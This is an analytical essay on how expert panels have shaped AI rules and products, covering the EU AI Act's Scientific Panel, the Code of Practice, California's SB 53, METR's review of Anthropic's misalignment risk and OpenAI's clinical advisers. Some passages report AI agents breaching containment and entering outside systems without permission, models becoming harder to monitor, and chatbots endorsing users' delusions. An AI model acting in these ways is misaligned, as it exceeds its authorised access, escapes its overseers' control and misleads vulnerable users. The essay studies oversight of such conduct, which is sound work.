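The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After months of discussion, their draft included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Metzinger wrote in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019) that industry members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and that the chair, a former president of Nokia, asked to have the word "non-negotiable" removed. The published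 guidelines used the phrase "critical concerns" instead, omitted some of the proposed prohibitions and weakened the rest.

This is one participant's account, and industry members did not all behave alike, since Bergmann had helped write the red lines. Metzinger also considered the guidelines the best anywhere at the time. But the process he describes doesn't require a majority or bad faith, because in a group that works by consensus, a determined minority can keep softening the text, most easily its prohibitions, until everyone accepts it.

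The group reversed some of this dilution two months after the guidelines appeared, when it recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals. Only legislators could make such a ban binding on companies, which they did in the AI Act. Its prohibition on social scoring has applied since February 2025.

The UN panel has a smaller share of industry members, though such members may bring knowledge that outsiders lack. Morse and colleagues proposed keeping them off the main committee but allowing up to three on each working group. This division is sensible because an engineer from Google can explain how a model works without voting on how seriously to describe its risks.

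### Disclosure, forums and citizens' juries

Reformers usually ask first for disclosure. UN panel members must declare financial, professional and personal interests that could cause a conflict, but Tucker and colleagues note that the public can't see the declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the EU publishes those of its AI panel. The UN panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and the UN does not say how much each gave or on what conditions.

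Publication would be easy and would let outsiders check complaints like Ukraine's. It would not have helped Metzinger, because everyone already knew who employed the members of his group. Members with a stake in a passage also need to let others write it. Tucker and colleagues therefore want a standing committee to enforce such rules, and pooled funding so that no donor can claim a particular report as its own.

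Complete separation may be impossible in such a small field. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the criticism has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear beside the article, so readers can take them into account.

Disclosure also does nothing for people who aren't represented on the panel. Almost all the UN panel's members are academics, executives or heads of research institutes. Ressa has been a target of online disinformation, but nobody sits on the panel because an algorithm refused them a job or a chatbot harmed their child. Stakeholder forums are supposed to fill this gap. At a meeting in Geneva alongside the Dialogue, groups convened by the Global Network Initiative and others concluded that such forums had given people places to talk, but rarely made clear how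 anyone's input affected the result. They described the inclusion of affected communities as largely symbolic. A panel could publish each submission with the panel's response, so that a disability group, for example, could see whether its evidence had changed the text.

Citizens' juries go further by asking ordinary people for a judgement. Organisers choose members by lot, adjusting the selection so that the jury resembles the population, and pay them to hear witnesses and deliberate for several days. In early 2019, researchers and the UK's data protection regulator held two juries of 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester. Over five days, the jurors considered when an AI system should be able to explain its decisions, even if that made it less accurate.

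*Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that the jurors preferred accuracy to explanation for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. Many specialists had assumed that people would want explanations for every use. The regulator drew on the results for its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, in which it tells organisations to fit the explanation to the context.

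Other public panels had less opportunity to influence decisions. During the Bletchley summit in 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to events around the summit. They wrote recommendations on how to govern AI, but the governments at the summit had not agreed to respond. In 2024, Belgium gathered 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to write a vision for AI in Europe, but negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

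The British juries considered a specific question for a regulator that was about to write guidance. Eighteen people can't represent a country precisely, and whoever picks the witnesses can steer the jury, so organisers should run several juries and let critics choose some of the witnesses. Juries would be a poor way to estimate how often a distress detector misses someone in danger, but they are much better suited to deciding whether one missed case is worse than 200 false alarms.

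## What public panels have changed in law and safety practice

The British juries influenced official guidance partly because a regulator was about to write it. The EU's Scientific Panel is even closer to decision-makers, because it advises an office that can demand documents from AI companies and fine them. Experts have also drafted a European code of practice, advised California on how to regulate the most advanced models, and graded companies' safety work. Their influence is hard to measure because officials and companies were often already moving toward what the experts recommended.

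### The Scientific Panel's powers

The panel supports the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. The panel has 60 members, the maximum allowed. Each country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and together these countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel. Up to 12 members can therefore come from elsewhere, and 11 currently do.

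During their two-year terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A ban on all contracts would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot. Members must also declare their other interests and any relevant interests of close relatives. Past jobs don't disqualify anyone, so Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, can be a member. This seems a reasonable compromise, because former employees know what to ask a company for.

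The rules do much less to make the panel independent of the AI Office. The Office helps to run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission chooses who works on each task and pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for an alert they prepare on their own initiative. In July 2026, the Office made one panel member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). He was still on the panel's published list in November. A panel this close to officials will probably find it easier to get their attention than to criticise them.

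The panel has two formal powers:

| | Qualified alert | Request for a company's information |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed | A simple majority of members (31 of 60) | At least a third of members (20 of 60) |
| Who starts it | Any members | The member leading a task for the panel |
| Time for the AI Office to decide | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| If the AI Office disagrees | It closes the alert | It refuses and gives reasons |

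The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the AI Act's most demanding category, models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model belongs in that category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This is a low bar for an alert because the panel doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, which would be very hard without access to it.

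An alert does not oblige the AI Office to act. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* lists these as demands for documents, independent evaluations and, in extreme cases, withdrawal of a model from the market. A company that fails to comply with a request for information or an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

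The two-week deadline is also not firm, because the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The same applies to requests for company information. An alert needs a majority of all 60 members, not just of those who vote, so if 15 don't reply, it needs 31 of the remaining 45, or 69%. The panel can avoid this problem if its own rules count silence as agreement.

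Requests for information must meet stricter conditions. The member leading the task must show that the work is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then weighs the request against the company's trade secrets. If it agrees, only the lead member and up to two contributors see the documents. The other 57 members may later have to vote on an alert without being able to read its main evidence.

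The Office has to report its decisions on these requests to the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board will therefore know about any refusal, but the public may never hear of it.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had some success in shaping these rules. The draft required a qualified majority, which is more than a simple one, for an alert. The institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) argued that this was too strict for a warning that triggers nothing automatically, and the final text requires only a simple majority. The institute also wanted the Commission to publish alerts, with the names of the model and company removed, and a summary of the AI Office's decision on each, but the final rules include neither proposal. Other groups may also have asked for the simple majority, so the change can't be credited to the institute alone.

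### The panel's first six months

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission's power to enforce them came a year later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel in the meantime. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

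The appointment was still timely in one respect, because the panel first met in the summer, around the time the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The Office needed the help, since only 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Sixty part-time advisers could add a good deal to a team of that size.

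That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside organisations' systems without permission. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control, whether developers can still monitor what their models are doing, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Since then, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered:

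- every case in which a model had breached containment
- whether any of these had affected the EU
- what the company had changed in its risk assessment, safety and security as a result

Answers to the question about every case could reveal incidents that neither company has made public. However, the Commission has not said which questions came from the panel, and most competent investigators would have thought of these three on their own.

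Much of the investigation had begun before the special meeting. The Commission sent requests about risk management to several AI companies in late August (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). By March 2026, before the panel existed, the Commission had also hired outside specialists, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to help it recognise signs of models evading human oversight (The Irish Times, 2026).

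A later request is a slightly better sign of the panel's influence. Uuk (2026) says in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed this subject on 9 October, but officials may have put it on the agenda because they already planned to ask about it.

The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert so far. The European Commission mentions none in its account of the panel's 23 November meeting or on its page about the panel. One could still exist, because alerts are not on the list of documents the Commission must publish. The panel's other work is at an early stage. At the November meeting, its first in person, members were still defining what they would do on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

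The lack of an alert may not be a failure, since the AI Office was already looking at these incidents. The power to issue alerts will matter more when officials have missed a danger or would prefer to leave a company alone.

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that it therefore does not cover incidents during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the Act covers a model's "whole life cycle". If the lawyers are right, the panel could correctly identify a risk that the AI Office has no power to reduce. Neither company has yet published a change in its safety practices that it attributes to the panel's questions.

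### A code drafted by independent experts

Experts had much more control over the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act calls for such a code to help companies comply until harmonised standards are ready. In September 2024, the AI Office named 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four drafting groups. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others could comment, but the chairs wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

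Everyone could comment, but not on equal terms, because the chairs held separate workshops with the companies that build general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained that this gave those companies privileged access. The chairs needed to know which tests a developer could realistically run, but they could have published a record of each workshop.

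The clearest change between drafts was in the list of risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess:

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed |
| Large-scale manipulation | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | No longer a separate risk |
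| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | No longer a separate risk |

The third draft of the Code removed discrimination from the list of risks that every developer must assess, over the objections of civil-society groups. Under the final Code, developers still have to consider whether a model threatens fundamental rights, but each company judges whether the threat is serious enough to count as a systemic risk. A developer that decides it is not has no further work to do on that threat, but must still assess all four listed risks in full.

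The removal of automated AI research looks less wise now than it did then. Fifteen months after the chairs published the Code, the European Commission put recursive self-improvement on the agenda of the Scientific Panel's special meeting. Four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs sit on that panel: Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. Their close knowledge of the Code will help if the AI Office revises it, but they may be slow to see faults in a text they wrote.

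The chairs also cut the number of safety and security commitments from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version. Because they merged some commitments, the count is a poor measure of how strict the Code is. The commitments also have important exceptions. For example, developers must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models unless a model is as safe as one already assessed, or they searched and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more of them.

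About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, and the leading Chinese developers did not sign either. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to find their own way to show that they do.

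A signatory with a highly capable model takes on several specific duties:

- It writes a safety framework that sets out which risks it will accept, and sends this to the AI Office.
- It sends the Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally before release.
- It reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a major cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

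Many of these companies already had safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. The chairs took much of the Code from these practices, so the fact that a signatory has a framework is weak evidence that the Code worked. The chairs added a duty to show the results to a regulator and deadlines that a company can't set for itself.

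It is hard to tell whether signatories now test their models more carefully, because they send their most informative reports to the AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where these would help others assess or reduce a risk. One discouraging sign is that the AI Office was not satisfied with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the Code, first volunteered about the summer's incidents. In an open letter that Uuk describes, supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

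Without the chairs, the AI Office would probably still have produced a code, because the AI Act called for one. It might have been closer to the companies' own frameworks, or officials might have written a stricter one that fewer companies signed. The chairs' main contribution was a text that most leading Western developers would accept and that still gave the regulator information it could act on.

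### California's working group and SB 53

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Newsom objected that it singled out large models without considering how people used them. He asked three experts to advise on a better approach: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

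The report neither supported nor opposed any bill. Three weeks later, State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, and said the changes were based on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it that September. SB 1047 came before the working group, so it is unusually good evidence of what legislators wanted without the experts' help.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
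|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Publish a redacted plan | Be open about safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a plan, follow it and report on each new model |
| Training data | No duty | Be open about how developers obtain data | No duty |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Encourage outside testing and protect good-faith testers from legal action | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no audit or legal protection |
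| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Developers must report; users may | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; the public may report |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protect whistleblowers, and consider covering more than breaches of law | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Which developers | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Don't rely on computing power alone; be wary of limits based on company size | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
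| Limits on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such recommendation | None |

The working group's influence is easiest to see in the row on incidents. The group wanted developers to be required to report incidents and users to be able to report them, and SB 53 provides for both. The bill's focus on transparency also fits the group's advice, although Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had already made a ban on risky releases politically difficult. SB 1047 included safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports, so legislators would almost certainly have proposed them again without the working group.

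The final law is weaker on outside checks than both SB 1047 and the report. A July 2025 version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. They also left out the legal protection for outside testers that the working group had specifically recommended, so the law does not protect a researcher who finds a dangerous fault by breaking a company's terms of use.

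Legislators also departed from the report by choosing a revenue threshold. The group was sceptical of thresholds based on a developer's size, since a small company can sometimes build a very capable model. Under SB 53, a developer with $400 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety plan, however dangerous its model is. The threshold spares start-ups the paperwork, which probably made it easier to pass.

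SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fall outside both categories. The group had expected the initial definition to be narrow and recommended updating it over time, so California could follow the report more closely by widening it.

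The law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic published a compliance framework the month before, and other large developers published theirs around the same time. Anthropic had supported the bill partly because it would make existing voluntary practices compulsory for every large developer. By that reasoning, the main change is that a company can no longer drop its safety plan when a competitor does. The maximum penalty is small, though, at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

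In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required. OpenAI denied this and said the plan's wording had been ambiguous. Before SB 53, critics who found such a gap could only embarrass the company. The law lets the state attorney general sue, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguer plans.

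The working group's ideas have reached beyond California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's own law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead writer of the California report, was also a vice-chair for the EU's Code. Companies subject to both the California and EU rules have to publish or submit similar plans, so it is rarely possible to say which rules changed their behaviour.

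### Outside experts who grade companies

Some experts try to influence companies directly rather than through legislation. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades. The institute's staff collect evidence on matters such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing from public documents and a questionnaire. The experts grade each area, and the institute averages the results.

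In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five (xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) received grades in the D range. No company got more than a D for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

These grades are more useful for comparing what companies disclose than how safe their products are. A company that runs excellent tests in private will score lower than one that publishes mediocre tests. The institute has also campaigned for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, so it is unlikely to run an index that gives every company a high grade. It reduces the risk of bias by having outside experts assign the grades and by publishing its evidence, but it still chooses the experts and the questions.

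There is little evidence that the index has changed any company's conduct. Meta and xAI both published safety frameworks in 2025, which the index rewards, but they had promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before the first index appeared. The index's July 2025 edition criticised companies for keeping their whistleblowing policies private, and found that only OpenAI had published its policy in full. Two months later, SB 53 required large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. If companies have improved their policies since then, the law is a more likely reason than the index.

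METR's work for companies is more detailed. On 20 October 2026, it published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

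The conclusion that the risk is low may still hold for a more capable model if good safeguards are the reason, but it could stop being true with the next release if the reason is the current model's limited ability. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR's private access let it see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A panel that relied on public documents, as the Future of Life Institute's largely does, would have missed this. But METR depends on companies' cooperation for such access, and a company that expects harsh criticism can decline the next review.

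Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see evidence that counted against the company. In October 2025, METR had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, so the practice has lasted at least a year. Six weeks is too short to expect major changes in response to the latest review. The next risk report will be a better test, because readers can check whether Anthropic has strengthened its monitoring or changed its methods on the points METR criticised.

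METR cannot make Anthropic do either. The AI Office has stronger powers. It could ask for the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public and have members of the Scientific Panel assess them.

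## What company panels have changed in products

Companies also choose their own advisers, who have no legal powers but can work on a product before its release. OpenAI has two such groups. It used the work of one, a group of clinicians, to retrain ChatGPT. But when the other, a council on well-being, objected to an erotic chat mode, OpenAI had already decided to go ahead.

### How clinicians shaped ChatGPT's replies

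The clinicians did more than review OpenAI's guidelines for good and bad replies. According to OpenAI, each of the roughly 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal replies to prompts, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, or giving general guidance.

In the published examples, ChatGPT now tells a user who prefers talking to AI over real people that it can add to what people offer but can't replace them. It plainly tells a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down, and encourages the user to contact a professional or a friend.

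OpenAI measured the October 2025 update in three ways:

| Type of conversation | Replies that met OpenAI's guidelines, August → October GPT-5 | Clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o: drop in undesired replies | OpenAI's estimate for real use: drop in replies that broke the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% → 92% | 39% (677 replies) | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% (630 replies) | 65% |
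| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 42% (507 replies) | About 80% |

The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated test showed. In the psychosis test, the share of failing replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, compared with the 39% drop the clinicians found. The two comparisons start from different models, so the results needn't match, but the way OpenAI built its test probably explains part of the gap.

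OpenAI produced the tests with its clinicians' help, and language models did the grading. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it exaggerates progress because a chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next. A model will usually do better on a second try at conversations chosen because the first try went wrong.

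Results on the older tests in the addendum support this explanation. Clinicians worked on self-harm too, but scores on the two existing self-harm tests rose by only 6 and 8.5 percentage points. Scores on the two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, rose by 65 and 47 points. The older tests had less room for improvement, and OpenAI had already spent longer on that problem, so selection is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

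The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so their ratings are also less reliable than they look. If each clinician called 70% of replies desirable, two who answered at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The observed agreement would then cover only about a third to a half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A score of 92% therefore measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's written guidelines, and many clinicians would disagree with some of the replies that passed.

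Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the clinicians, since OpenAI didn't train a second model without their help. Their influence is easier to identify in a later feature, "safety summaries", which are short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says clinicians helped decide when the system should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation might matter and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. An engineer would struggle to make these clinical judgements alone. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so some contained mistakes, which could make ChatGPT wrongly treat someone as a danger to themselves.

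### What outside tests found

Independent researchers have confirmed that newer models do better, though by less than OpenAI's largest figures suggest. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They replayed 589 excerpts to a range of models and had GPT-5.1 judge each new reply. GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, in 50.3% of cases, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a later model.

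The study also gives a rough idea of how much selection can matter. The researchers deliberately picked harmful conversations, and 86.2% of the original replies in them were delusional. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when it answered the same messages again, 50.3% of its new replies were delusional. The rate was 36 points lower without any retraining, although some of the original replies came from other models.

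Some of the later progress only reversed a decline that came with GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, had a delusional rate of 32.3%. GPT-5.4 scored about 21% on sycophancy, roughly the same as GPT-4 Turbo. A company that compares its new model only with GPT-4o is comparing it with a model that performed unusually poorly.

Long conversations remain a problem. OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in them, apparently on a test in which users ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so a model could do well by refusing. Moore and colleagues instead checked whether models actively discouraged self-harm, and the failure rate rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when they added 350 earlier messages to the conversation.

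Emotional reliance was OpenAI's best category, at 97%, but researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found the new model still poor at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). The researchers also found it much better in simulated crises. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT's Media Lab, tested GPT-5 and three other models on 2,160 scenarios based on 18 documented cases of harm. Across all four models, 37% of the graded replies made further harm more likely. The researchers used GPT-5 to help write the scenarios and a smaller version of it to grade the replies, so the test was not fully independent of OpenAI's technology.

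A newer model may also improve on one measure and get worse on another. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that crisis detection in mental-health conversations rose from 8.03 for GPT-4o to 8.95 for GPT-5-mini on a ten-point scale, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. The fall was steepest in a scenario about panic attacks.

A model's safety gains can disappear in the next release. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested how often models gave harmful replies about suicide and self-harm, and recorded rates of 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. The chatbot Ash scored 0.4%, but it was built for mental-health support, so the comparison between OpenAI's own models is more informative. If the result holds up, clinicians would need to check every new version, because their work on one doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

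The improvements are also concentrated in the areas where OpenAI asked for help. *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* (Mello-Klein) describes a Northeastern University study of eight popular chatbots, including ChatGPT. Safeguards around suicide had improved, but with little prompting the chatbots explained doses of illegal drugs, ways to suppress appetite and how to hide postpartum depression from a doctor. They did this even when the fictional user was a minor. OpenAI had said in September 2025 that it was adding clinicians with expertise in eating disorders and substance use, so a failure to consider these subjects can't explain why protection was still missing a year later.

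None of these tests measures whether fewer people come to harm. The nearest evidence comes from hospital records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of about 216,000 patients at one American medical centre and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Of these cases, 24 dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but by then far more people were using chatbots and doctors had begun to ask about it. A study that compared cases before and after October 2025, and adjusted for growth in use, would be a better test of the clinicians' work.

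### The Expert Council and parental controls

OpenAI's second group is much smaller. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the first eight members on 14 October. Most were researchers in psychology, psychiatry, child development and the use of technology. Their task is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The company promised regular meetings but kept every decision for itself: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It said it would share what came out of the work but did not commit to publishing the council's advice or replying to it.

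The council's membership drew criticism at once. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* mainly criticizes the omission named in its headline, and adds that OpenAI seemed more interested at first in discussing ChatGPT's possible benefits to mental health. By 2026, OpenAI's clinicians included suicide prevention specialists. But the clinicians work on how the model behaves, while OpenAI consults the council about its broader approach, including whether a new kind of product is healthy.

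The council contributed most clearly to ChatGPT's parental controls, which let a parent link accounts with a teenager, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects acute distress. Before it formally announced the council, OpenAI consulted individual members about which controls to build first and how to notify parents. Their comments also led OpenAI to change the tone of the alerts so that they would sound caring to both the parent and the teenager.

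The advisers therefore influenced the wording and the order of the work, but there is no sign that they persuaded OpenAI to build the controls. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over ChatGPT's conversations with him. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced the controls on 2 September and promised them within a month. OpenAI says it had begun work on family features earlier that year, so the lawsuit may have sped up an existing plan. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test for harm to children. The inquiry came too late to have prompted the announcement, but it gave OpenAI another reason to keep its promise.

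In the finished controls, alerts about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late, a serious fault that careful wording couldn't fix. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that reviews technology for families, reported the delays in October 2025. The controls also worked only if parents knew about them, set them up and got their teenager's agreement. The group credited ChatGPT with "meaningful progress" but still rated it "High Risk" for teenagers.

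OpenAI went further in August 2026 by launching ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version with extra protections, while it faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people (ABC11, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). Common Sense Media tested it and found that it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026) adds that some promised safeguards did not work as OpenAI had described. A company can consult good advisers about a design and still fail to build what it described, so advisers also need to test the finished product.

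### The dispute over erotic chat

On the day OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults. He presented this as a way to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). The announcement surprised even his staff.

Three months later, in January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access them. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the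 members it intended to proceed.

OpenAI kept working on the mode, but the launch slipped from December 2025 to early 2026, and in early March the company delayed it again to focus on other products. The Journal then published its account of the council's objections. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that it had shelved the mode indefinitely. It wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first.

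The council was one of several sources of pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* describe most of the others:

| Pressure | What happened | How far it could explain the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Unanimous opposition in January | OpenAI did not stop at the time, but later gave a similar concern as a reason |
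| Age checks | The system took about 12% of minors for adults at one stage | A strong reason for delay |
| Training | Models produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out | A strong reason for delay |
| Investors | Some saw little profit and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation | Possibly decisive |
| Staff | Some objected, and one senior employee left | Added to the pressure |
| Lawsuits | At least eight over users' deaths by March | Made another scandal more costly |
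| FTC inquiry | Began in September 2025 | Did not deter the announcement a month later |

The faulty age checks would probably have delayed the launch even without the council's advice. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so a system with a 12% error rate could have classed 12 million of them as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* quotes the company's defence that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Even if that is true, an error rate that is tolerable for choosing a default setting can be far too high for controlling access to erotica.

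Legal pressure existed before the announcement, so it can't by itself explain the change of mind, but it did grow. In February 2026 a Californian court combined several mental-health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and in March the company listed such lawsuits among the main risks to its business. That listing gave investors who might have ignored a warning from psychologists a financial reason to take it seriously.

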